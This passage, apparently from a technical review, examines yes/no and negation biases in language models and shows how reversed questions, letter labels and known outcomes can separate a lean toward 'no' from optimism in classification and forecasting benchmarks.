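| German | −0.04 | −0.15 | +0.16 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Polish | +0.27 | +0.17 | +0.07 | +0.62 | +0.32 |

Having no opinion means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, so it could only make the gap negative. Most of these gaps are positive, so the models mostly lean toward "yes" on this pair. Braun's English results better fit a habit of rejecting whatever description the question offers, by saying "no" to "Do you agree?" and "yes" to "Do you disagree?"

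The neutral wording was sometimes biased too. On the liability task, Llama-3.1-8B chose "Cap" over "Uncapped" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses, although only half of them had a cap. When the question was changed to yes/no, the model answered "yes" for 37 percent of the clauses, and its accuracy rose from 50 to 80 percent. Much of the shift toward "no" on this task therefore corrected the model's earlier bias toward "Cap".

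Comparing the models' answers with the correct ones avoids this problem. Braun's detailed counts for four of the seven English tasks imply that the correct share of "yes" over all the English questions is between 41 and 59 percent. Gemma therefore answered "yes" too often to the plain yes/no questions (71 percent), while Mistral, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o did so too rarely (37 or 38 percent). Hasan and colleagues also found that the direction of the lean varies by model. *RBCorr* (2026), by contrast, reports a moderate lean toward "no" on yes/no datasets in every model it covers, usually weaker in larger models and in instruction-trained ones.

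Braun used only one prompt per wording and only legal texts. Every yes/no prompt listed "Yes" before "No", so a preference for the second answer would look the same as a preference for "no".

### A cautious opinion or a favorite word

Reversing a question can show whether a model's answers reflect an opinion or a lean toward one word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reports what models answered when asked whether an action was wise, and then whether it was unwise or a mistake. Three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral-24B said "yes" to "wise" 19 to 36 percent of the time and "yes" to the reversed questions 75 to 90 percent of the time, so they were cautious under both wordings. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B said "yes" to "wise" 15 to 20 percent of the time, but they also said "yes" to the reversed questions only 9 to 26 percent of the time, apart from one case at 43 percent.

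An evaluator who asked only whether the action was wise would conclude that all nine models are cautious, but asking only whether it was unwise would suggest that the Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B favor acting in 75 to 90 percent of cases.

### "No" in place of "I don't know"

Researchers had found the lean toward "no" earlier in tests of reasoning. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (August 2024) gave models questions with a proposed answer, such as "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" The models were usually right when they said "yes", but they rejected many correct answers, and they were more confident in "no" than in "yes".

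Yu and colleagues looked for the cause in attention heads, the components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. The instructions told the model to answer "Yes" or "No", and some heads gave more weight to the "No" in that instruction. If a head gives the two words weights of a(yes) and a(no), its score at one position in the text is

(a(yes) + a(no)) × log(a(no) / a(yes)),

and the researchers added this up over the positions after the instruction. Weights of 0.1 on "Yes" and 0.3 on "No" give 0.4 × log 3 = 0.44. The total over all heads had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.63 with confidence in "no" across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Between 74 and 80 percent of the highest-scoring heads were the same for factual, mathematical and logical questions, so these heads seem to favor "No" whatever the question is about.

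To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned the highest-scoring heads on questions that the model knew the answer to but had wrongly answered "no". Every correct answer in this training was "yes", so too much of it could have made the model lean toward "yes". They therefore stopped once the score fell to its level on questions the model already got right. The models then wrongly answered "no" less often, with no loss of overall accuracy.

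In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Song, Yu and Yoon, members of the same group, studied when the lean appears. They first sorted questions by whether a model knew the answer, had it wrong or didn't know. They did this without asking yes/no questions, so that the lean could not affect the sorting. If a question was originally yes/no, the model instead chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know", and the researchers kept the question only if the model made the same choice with the options in three different orders.

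They then asked each question in two formats. One required "yes" or "no", and the other offered two lettered statements with the same meanings. For each format, they subtracted accuracy on questions where "yes" was right from accuracy on questions where "no" was right. They measured negative bias as half the difference between the two formats' results. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o.

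The bias was strongest on questions the models didn't know the answer to, where it was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The low odds that any one answer is correct can't explain a difference between the formats. They might make "no" a reasonable reply to "Is the answer X?" for a model that knows nothing, but they apply equally to the lettered statements. The models seem to default to "no" when they lack knowledge, whereas people who guess tend to say "true". GPT-4o had a stronger bias than Mistral-7B, despite being larger.

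Adding an "I don't know" option gives more direct evidence. For questions where "yes" was right but the model didn't know the answer, the first two columns below show the share of its original "yes" and "no" answers, respectively, that changed to "I don't know". The last column shows the drawback, which is the share of correct "no" answers that also changed even though the model knew the answer.

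| Model | "Yes" answers that changed | "No" answers that changed | Correct, known "no" answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 79% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 94% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 14% | 41% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 62% | 7% |

Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's mistaken "no" answers stood in for "I don't know". But adding "I don't know" as an option also removed most of its correct "no" answers, so whether the option helps depends heavily on the model.

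Giving the models a passage that contained the answer also reduced the bias, though not completely. Asking them to reason step by step usually increased it. Reasoning consistently improved the models' scores when they chose between lettered statements, but it helped little with yes/no answers and sometimes made them worse.

The attention scores only partly match this. For Llama-3.1-8B on unknown questions, the score fell from 5.71 to 1.63 with a passage, in line with the smaller bias. It also fell slightly, to 4.93, with step-by-step reasoning, although reasoning usually increased the bias. The comparison is rough because the scores with reasoning are averages over a much longer text, but attention to the word "No" is probably not the whole cause of the bias.

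A simpler remedy keeps the yes/no question and adds "(A) Yes (B) No" below it, so the model answers with a letter. This reduced the lean toward "no" in most cases for every model except Mistral-7B.

### Earlier messages and the user's opinion

Earlier messages in a conversation can also push a model toward "no". *AMEL* (2026) measured how they affect judgments about computer code, online content and meals. The most common answer changed in 15.3 percent of all cases and in 29 percent of cases about code. Earlier "no" judgments pushed models toward "no", but earlier "yes" judgments did not push them as strongly toward "yes". The average shift was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but it would build up a lean toward "no" in a program that checks many items in one conversation.

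*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines how a user's stated opinion affects a model's answers. On arithmetic questions without an opinion, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini leaned clearly toward "no", by 4 to 5 percentage points. On moral questions, a user's opinion shifted GPT-5-mini's answers toward "no" by up to 23 points and Sonnet 4.6's by up to 26. Measuring the lean on neutral prompts may therefore greatly underestimate it in conversations where users state their opinions.

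Averaging the estimates of A from a question and its negation removes a constant lean toward yes or no, but only if the lean doesn't push either probability below 0 or above 1. Suppose a model's real estimate for A is 0.9 and its lean lowers every "yes" probability by 0.2. It answers 0.7 to "Is A true?" For "Is A not true?" the lean would lower 0.1 to −0.1, but a probability can't be negative, so the model answers 0. The averaged estimate is (0.7 + 1 − 0) / 2 = 0.85, which is below the real estimate by 0.05, half of the 0.1 cut off at zero.

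### Separating opinion, word, position and verdict

In an ordinary yes/no question, "yes" is a particular word, usually comes first in the list of answers, and affirms what the question asks. A model could be biased toward any of these three features. Huang designed an experiment to separate them, using twenty moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide and ransom payments. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings, answered 1.35 million prompts. The first version of the paper appeared in July 2026 under a title that attributed yes/no bias to answer order and wording. Huang revised and retitled it in November, and the results now include a bias that is due to neither order nor wording.

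The design varies three features of the prompt.

- The question is either "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?" A model with a settled opinion changes its answer, while a model attached to "no" gives the same answer to both.
- The prompt lists either "yes" or "no" first. This exposes a preference for a position.
- Letters can replace the words, with "A" meaning yes and "B" meaning no, or the other way round. This exposes a preference for a letter, and it also takes away the words "yes" and "no".

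With letters, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each dilemma. To calculate the effects, let Y be +1 if the answer affirms the question and −1 if it denies it. Let V be +1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose", let L be +1 when "A" means yes and −1 when it means no, and let O be +1 when the affirmative answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. Averages over the eight versions then give four separate quantities:

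opinion = average of V × Y

verdict attachment = average of Y

letter preference = average of L × Y

position preference = average of O × Y.

A respondent who always approves of the action scores 1 for opinion, and one who always picks "A" scores 1 for letter preference. Both score 0 for everything else. Verdict attachment is a tendency to answer yes regardless of the question's polarity, which letter means yes, or which answer comes first.

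Verdict attachment also equals the average polarity gap with letters in place of words. If a model affirms "approve" with probability p and "oppose" with probability n, Y averages 2p − 1 for the first question and 2n − 1 for the second, so their mean is p + n − 1.

### Two models with different problems

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna seem to be at opposite extremes.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
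|---|---|---|
| Average gap with "yes" listed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part that stays with "yes" and "no" in either order | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position (by subtraction) | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, measured with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to almost everything, whether the question was about approving or opposing. This lean was mostly toward the word "no" and partly toward the second position. When it answered with letters, it was about equally likely to affirm and deny. The numbers are approximate because Huang's program could read only 81 percent of Sonnet 4.5's yes/no answers, and the letter result covers only 11 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis. A version with the digits 1 and 2 covered all 18 and gave −0.13, still far from −0.91.

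An ordinary audit would ask Luna "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" and record "yes" or "no". The "yes" rates would sum to 0.92, which is nearly consistent, and reversing the order of the answers would change little. But when Luna answers with letters instead of words, the same two rates sum to 1.42. The audit doesn't detect this because "yes" is always both a word and an affirmation, so only their combined effect can be measured. If the two effects add up, the words must pull Luna toward "no" by about 0.45 and mask its tendency to affirm. A developer who audited Luna with "yes" and "no" and then had it answer with letters could introduce a large lean toward "yes" without knowing it.

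Luna's result also held with labels other than A and B, at +0.38 for digits and +0.39 for plus and minus signs. The attachment was smaller in other models with reasoning off. For example, it was +0.26 for Claude Sonnet 5, +0.22 for GPT-5.4-mini, and close to zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5.

The result depends on how Huang reversed the question. Huang first changed only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". In a follow-up with three models, Huang replaced the whole question with one about the alternative course of action. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer clearly different from zero. The part that stays with "yes" and "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29, so an ordinary audit with these questions would have found a bias. Drift over time probably doesn't explain the change, because Luna's average opinion changed by only 0.001 when Huang repeated identical prompts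 days later. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to one pair of questions and is not a fixed property of Luna.

Newer models have a similar mix of opposing biases. Huang and colleagues tested eight models in six languages, and all eight leaned toward "no" in every language when they answered plain questions in words. The polarity gap averaged −0.22, and the lean, defined as half that gap, averaged −0.11. When the same models chose between lettered statements, their average preferences were smaller on the same scale, at +0.08 for the statement containing the question's own term and +0.05 for the one listed second. The preference for the question's term could reflect a tendency to affirm or a tendency to repeat a word, and this test doesn't distinguish between them.

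### Easy questions can hide a bias

Yes/no bias was largest on dilemmas where a model had no strong opinion, and it nearly disappeared where the model was decided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve. Let θ be the model's opinion of an action, measured separately with numerical ratings and running from −1 to 1. The probability that its answer favors the action is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

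where m is the size of the push from the answer format, and its sign changes when the question is reversed. A smaller s means that the model moves more abruptly from rejecting actions to favoring them.

Suppose m and s are both 0.2. For a dilemma with θ = 0, the two forms of the question give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, so the measured bias is large. With θ = 0.8, they give 0.95 and 0.99, even though the push is the same. An evaluator who used only easy questions would hardly notice it.

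A low average bias is therefore stronger evidence of consistency for some models than for others. Gemini 3 Flash had a low bias, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, and the curve suggests that two large opposite pushes were canceling out. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off also had a low bias, but 17 of the 18 were close calls for it, so its result is much better evidence of consistency.

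Huang also tested whether the curve could predict bias on ten new dilemmas for Claude Haiku 4.5. The predicted average pull from the answer words was −0.44, and the actual average was −0.49. For position, the predicted average was −0.37 and the actual average was −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and for position, reusing the old average would have been more accurate. An evaluator should measure the bias again on questions that resemble the intended use, including hard ones.

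### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the largest biases in Huang's tests. The average gap moved toward zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. For Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning shrank the preference for the second position from −0.13 to −0.02 but had no clear effect on the preference for an answer word.

Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22 as reasoning increased. Its yes/no gap did not reflect this change, staying at about −0.08 at all three reasoning levels. GPT-5.4-mini's gap rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting, then fell to +0.11 at the high one.

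These results differ from those of Song and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning usually increased the lean toward "no". They tested older models on factual questions and measured the difference between two formats, so both findings could be right.

Turning on a reasoning setting also doesn't guarantee that the model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens on 99 percent of requests, and Luna produced none on 61 percent. Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens but typically used seven tokens. To test whether reasoning helps, an evaluator has to record how much reasoning the model did.

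### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the answer format causes the bias, one remedy is to remove the format. Huang asked models to state in their own words what they would do, and two other models then classified each reply. This worked well on the dilemmas, where both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies that both scored, and they disagreed only about whether a reply made a decision at all.

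To check that the replies reflected the models' opinions, Huang compared them with the numerical ratings and with yes/no answers averaged over both forms of the question and both orders. The median correlation was 0.87 in each comparison, so free text and careful balancing led to similar judgments. But with free text, the evaluator does not have to identify and balance every feature of the answer format.

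Free-text replies make confidence harder to measure because each gives a decision and not a probability. An evaluator could ask many times and count the decisions, but in Huang's rating questions 40 percent of repeated prompts got identical answers every time, so repetition may reveal little about how sure a model is. The dilemmas are also well known, and models may be less ready to give a definite answer to obscure factual questions.

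Correcting the probabilities would take less work. Hasan and colleagues point to a 2021 method that estimates a model's lean toward yes or no by giving it an input with no content, then adjusts its answers. This method is better suited to a lean that is the same for every question than to one that grows when the model lacks knowledge, the decision is close or the user has stated an opinion.

The table lists a test and a remedy for each cause. It leaves out optimism, a model's tendency to overestimate how often events happen, because detecting it requires known outcomes.

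| Cause | Test that exposes it | Remedy and result |
|---|---|---|
| Misread "not" | Compare the gaps on claims the model accepts and rejects | "Is it false that...?" caused fewer errors than most negated wordings |
| Preference for "yes" or "no" as a word | Reverse the question, then repeat with letters | "(A) Yes (B) No" reduced the lean in three of four models; free text avoids the words |
| Preference for a position | Reverse the order of the answers | Average both orders; reasoning nearly removed it in Sonnet 4.6 |
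| Attachment to affirming | Reverse the question, using letters with both meanings | Reasoning halved it in Luna; rewriting the whole question cut it further but exposed a lean toward "no" |
| Pull toward the question's own term | Name the opposite term in the question | Average both wordings |
| Missing knowledge | Compare questions the model can and can't answer | A passage with the answer helped; "I don't know" helped but cost some correct answers |
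| Attention to "No" in the instructions | Compare the attention on "Yes" and "No" | Fine-tuning the heads reduced wrongly rejected answers |
| Earlier messages | Ask with and without the earlier messages | Use a new conversation for each question |
| The user's opinion | Ask with and without the opinion, in both wordings | Average both wordings; some bias remains when an answer is at 0 or 1 |

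## Telling a yes-lean from optimism in forecasts

A model that gives future events too much probability may have any of three problems. It may have a yes-lean, which raises the probability of whatever outcome the question names. It may overestimate how fast the world changes. Or it may be optimistic and overestimate the probability of good outcomes. Averaging the answers to a question and its opposite largely removes a yes-lean but not the other two problems, so an evaluator needs to know which one the model has.

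The three problems have different effects on the probability of "yes", depending on the question.

| Question | Yes-lean | Expecting too much change | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a vaccine by March? | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| Will the war spread by March? | Too high | Too high | Too low |
| Will the ceasefire still hold in March? | Too high | Too low | Too high |
| Will the famine still be going on in March? | Too high | Too low | Too low |

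In most forecasting questions "yes" means that something changes, as in the first two rows. A yes-lean and a tendency to overestimate change then both make the probability of "yes" too high. Reversing the question separates them. A model with a yes-lean will also give too much probability to "Will there still be no vaccine in March?", while a model that overestimates change will give it too little.

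### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure optimism by asking about success and failure separately. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student who has attended most classes and is preparing for a final exam. One question asks for the probability that the student passes, and another for the probability that the student does not pass. From the two answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, they calculated

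Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

They called a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models they tested in English were optimistic. GLM-4.7-flash had the highest Skew, at +16.6, and GPT-5.4 had +10.0. The two exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Another 15 items, used as a control, included the relevant rate, for example that a graduate program admits 25 percent of applicants. Every model answered with the stated rate, so the offset was zero.

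Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models that developers trained from them.

| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
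| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the Skew of all five Qwen models and raised that of all four Llama models. According to the paper's abstract, post-training also sets the sign of the bias, but the Qwen chat models have Skews of both signs. Models within a family share much of their training, so five Qwen results are weaker evidence than five independent ones. Also, only 11 percent of the Mistral base model's replies contained a readable answer, as did about 60 percent of those from the two Llama-3.1 base models.

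### Why Skew can't detect optimism

Removing the brackets from the formula gives

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100,

which is the polarity gap in percentage points. Success and failure have the same role in it, so exchanging them changes nothing. A model that gives every student an 80 percent chance of passing and a 20 percent chance of failing has a Skew of zero, even if only half of them pass. So does a model that says 20 and 80.

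One of the paper's examples shows the problem. GPT-5.4 gave the student in the exam scenario a 72 percent chance of passing and a 20 percent chance of not passing. The Skew is −8, and the paper calls this response pessimistic. The Skew would also have been −8 if GPT-5.4 had said 20 percent for passing and 72 percent for not passing.

Unless the true chance is known, a Skew of +10 is equally good evidence of optimism and of pessimism, even if the bias affects only one of the two answers. Suppose a model gives a student a 60 percent chance of passing and a 50 percent chance of not passing. If the true chance of passing is 50 percent, the model has overrated success, but if it is 60 percent, the model has overrated failure.

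The paper's robustness checks don't separate a yes-lean from optimism either. Changing the subject of the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "your friend" moved the Skew by less than two points in the two models tested. This makes flattery an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out a yes-lean, which doesn't depend on who the student is. A warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate from 49.5 to 46.0, and the paper compares this drop with the model's Skew of +10.0 to argue that most of the bias survived. However, a model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its estimates of success and raise those of failure by the same amount, leaving its Skew unchanged. The zero offset on items with stated rates is also what we would expect from a yes-lean, because Huang's experiments on moral dilemmas found that yes/no bias nearly disappears when a model is sure of its answer.

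### The two components of Skew

Cho and Koshiyama recognize part of this problem. They split Skew into two components, the average P(success) minus 50 and the average P(failure) minus 50. If both are positive, they call the pattern "compound overclaim". They reserve "classical optimism" for models that rate success above 50 and failure below it. The distinction is sensible, but it undermines the main result, because a classical optimist's two components have opposite signs and partly or wholly cancel in the Skew.

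They report the components for six models, from a pilot with five runs per question. The last column below is the averaged estimate of success, calculated from the other figures.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Averaged estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
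| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

None of the six models is a classical optimist. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 rate success below 50 and failure above 50, which the paper defines as pessimism, although its main results list both as optimistic. The averaged estimates are all within about five points of one another, and Sonnet 4.6, supposedly the most pessimistic model, rates success slightly higher than those two models do.

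Even the averaged estimates can't show whether a model is optimistic, because the scenarios are invented and nobody knows how often such students pass. The paper describes Sonnet 4.6 as underestimating opportunities while judging failure almost accurately, but this assumes the right answer is 50 on average. If 35 percent of the projects in such scenarios succeed, all six models are optimistic. The questions also always worded success affirmatively and failure as its negation, so a difference between the components could come from how a model handles "not". Including scenarios where the negated outcome is good ("the illness does not return") would fix this.

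The same objection applies more strongly to a smaller test in the paper, in which seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative. Six had a negative Skew, the lowest being −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B, and the paper calls them cautious. But "approve the bike lanes as proposed" and "postpone the decision for further study" are contraries, so a model can consistently give both low ratings. A Skew of −69.6 means only that the two ratings added up to about 30 on average.

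OptimismBench is still useful as a measurement of the polarity gap in recent models. When they wrote their estimates as numbers, 14 of 16 models gave too much probability, on average, to the outcomes they were asked about. This is the opposite of the lean toward "no" that Braun reported for classification, so a lean measured on one kind of task should not be used to correct another. Across 17 models and six languages, the gaps varied much more between models (a standard deviation of 7.2 points) than between languages (1.5 points). The true gaps may be somewhat larger than reported, because Cho and Koshiyama reviewed the wording of any scenario whose two answers had a sum that differed from 100 by more than 20 points on average, and rewording those scenarios would tend to shrink the Skew.

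### Splitting the error when outcomes are known

Real forecasting questions eventually have answers, which makes it possible to separate a yes-lean from a mistaken belief. Let f be the share of events that happened. The average signed errors on the two wordings are

e1 = average p − f

e2 = average n − (1 − f).

As noted earlier, their sum is the mean polarity gap. Half their difference is the average error about the events themselves:

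(e1 − e2) / 2 = average s − f,

where s is the averaged estimate. The error on the original wording is then the error about the events plus half the gap, and the error on the reversed wording is half the gap minus the error about the events.

Suppose 30 of 100 events happened. A model's average probability was 0.45 when asked whether they would happen and 0.65 when asked whether they would not. Its errors are e1 = 0.45 − 0.30 = +0.15 and e2 = 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05. The gap, e1 + e2, is +0.10, and the yes-lean adds half of that, 0.05, to the error on the original wording. The error about the events is (0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10, so the model expects too many of them even after the yes-lean is removed. An evaluator who used only the second wording would see an error of −0.05 and think the model was nearly accurate.

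The split doesn't show why the model expects too many events. To find out why, the evaluator can sort the events into good and bad ones. Suppose all of them are changes, and the error about the events is +0.10 for good changes and +0.02 for bad ones. If the effects of optimism and of expecting too much change simply add up, expecting too much change accounts for the average, 0.06, and optimism for half the difference, 0.04. The evaluator could check this result by adding questions about things staying the same.

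Questions whose answers are neither good nor bad news also help tell a yes-lean from optimism. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability that a stock's scaled return "falls" in a given range and the probability that it "does not fall" there. If the range is centered on zero, optimism is unlikely to explain an error in either answer.

The data needed to separate a yes-lean from optimism already exist in some cases. For example, Paleka and colleagues collected forecasts for questions with known outcomes and for their negations, but they reported consistency and accuracy rather than signed errors.

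### A study with only one wording

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) reports average signed errors of +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude Sonnet and +0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. It used only one prompt, which asked for the probability "that this event will happen". These errors are values of e1, so each may include a yes-lean.

For the lean to explain all of a model's error, the gap would need to be twice that error, or +0.236 for GPT-4o, +0.142 for Claude Sonnet and +0.280 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The largest average gap among the 16 models in OptimismBench's main comparison was 0.166. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore seem likely to have expected too many events to happen, though neither was among those 16 models and a different prompt could produce a larger gap. A model may also have leaned toward "no", in which case its error about the events was even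 larger than e1.

The models may also have known some of the outcomes from their training data. On 154 questions, all three gave a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05 and were right. Errors on those questions are close to zero, so each model's average error on the other 414 must be higher than its overall average, at roughly +0.16, +0.10 and +0.19. A yes-lean would have to be even larger to explain these errors.

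The errors differed by topic, from +0.074 for geopolitics to +0.249 for technology. A constant yes-lean would raise the error on every topic equally, so it can't explain the difference. Human forecasters on Metaculus had almost the same error on technology questions before ChatGPT's release, +0.250, and the study suggests that the models learned their biases from people. That is plausible, but the human figure comes from only 16 questions. The errors of models and people are also measured against largely the same outcomes, so if a few expected events happened not to occur, both errors would rise together. The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors has the same weakness, since two forecasters who answer 0.5 to every question have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a belief about any particular event.

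Asking the same models the opposite questions would resolve most of the uncertainty about whether they lean toward yes or toward optimism. The outcomes are known, and the whole study cost about $20 to $30 in model fees.

### Question sets that mostly resolve "no"

In several forecasting benchmarks, most questions resolved "no". Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports that only 12 percent of 200 market questions from ForecastBench and 22 percent of 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems resolved "yes". In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), 28.5 percent of 965 test questions based on news events resolved "yes". *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) is an exception, since 178 of its 287 questions, or 62 percent, resolved "yes".

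A forecaster who gives every question the same probability f, the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", gets a Brier score of f(1 − f). The last column shows the score of a model with a strong no-lean that answers 0.3 to every question.

| Question set | Resolved "no" | Brier score, always answering f | Brier score, always answering 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions | 88% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
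| Metaculus AI tournament | 78% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| News events | 72% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Yesterday's Tomorrows | 38% | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The model that always answers 0.3 looks like a decent forecaster on the ForecastBench questions, but a two-way score would show that it isn't. Comparing a model with the constant forecast f also helps. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) makes this comparison on about 1,500 Polymarket questions that had resolved since June 2025. The constant forecast scored 0.216, which implies that the outcomes were split about 68 to 32. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, which is worse than giving the same forecast for every question.

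A no-lean can also improve the score of a model with some skill. Lowering every forecast by an amount d changes the average Brier score by d² − 2d × e1, as long as no forecast goes below zero. The score improves when d is less than twice the average error e1. If a model overestimates how often events happen, a no-lean will partly cancel the error on the usual wording, and the developers may conclude that the model's beliefs are sound.

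Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, found that models tended to call most events unlikely. They warned that this tendency suits many datasets without reflecting real forecasting ability. The Metaculus study found the opposite tendency, possibly because it used different models and questions. Neither result shows whether the tendency comes from the model's beliefs or from its use of "yes".

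The share of "no" answers depends largely on how people write questions. Murphy's ForecastBench sample included 20 questions about whether a vaccine for a disease would exist within a few months, which all resolved "no", and five about whether a swimmer would still hold a world record, which all resolved "yes". Nothing changed in either case. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes another common type, which asks whether a large institution will, within the next three months, do what it has announced. The answer is almost always "no", because such institutions move slowly. A model that treats announcements as reliable would give probabilities that are too high on these questions, even if it had no yes-lean.

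Questions generated from news reports after the fact can be biased in the other direction. Paleka and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the news covers events that happened and rarely mentions uninteresting ones that didn't. They also caution against comparing Brier scores across question sets with different shares of "yes" answers, since f(1 − f) alone ranges from 0.11 to 0.24 in the table.

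### What training rewards teach

Training a model on questions that mostly resolve "no" may create the no-lean. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news-based questions, 27 percent of which resolved "yes". The model wrote eight forecasts for each question, and the training made those with above-average scores more likely. Because most questions resolved "no", the forecasts that gave "yes" a lower probability usually scored better.

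They repeated the training with five different strictly proper scoring rules as the reward. The rules differ in which errors they penalize most. For instance, Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 0.5. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from less systematic bias, more information about the outcomes, or less random noise. The last three columns give these estimates as percentages of the original model's Brier score.

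| Reward | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | | | |
| Log score | 0.165 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

For four of the five rewards, most of the improvement came from reduced bias. The log and Brier rewards led to similar accuracy but different amounts of bias. Turtel and colleagues repeated both with three random seeds and estimated a probability above 99.9 percent that the log reward left less bias. They compared the sizes of the biases, not their directions, but the trained models made many more low forecasts than the original model, so the original model's forecasts were probably too high on average.

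Each question had only one wording, so the model could have learned either to expect fewer of these events or to give a lower probability to every question. Suppose that before training, its average probability was 0.385 for events that happen 28.5 percent of the time and 0.615 for their opposites. These averages are coherent because they sum to 1, but the model expects too many events. If it learned to expect fewer, the averages would become 0.285 and 0.715, and both errors would disappear. If it only learned to subtract 0.10 from every probability, they would become 0.285 and 0.515. It would score just as well on the original questions, but its error on the opposites would double from −0.10 to −0.20. The averages would then sum to 0.80, a gap of −0.20, and the model would still overestimate the events by 0.10 when averaged over both wordings.

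Testing the trained models on reversed questions would show which lesson they learned. Adding the reverse of every question to the training data would also remove the reward for learning the second lesson.

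## Reading confidence from the model's internal activations

When a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its denial 0.6, the contradiction may already exist in the model's internal state, or it may arise only when the model turns that state into "yes" or "no". Anyone with access to the model's weights can investigate this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers the model computes as it reads. If the contradiction arises only in that last step, a probe might give a better confidence estimate than the model's answer, although probes have their own problems with polarity.

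### What a linear probe measures

A model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. After each layer, every token has its own list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers usually probe the last token, because its activations can draw on everything before it. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

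probability that the statement is true = σ(w · h + b).

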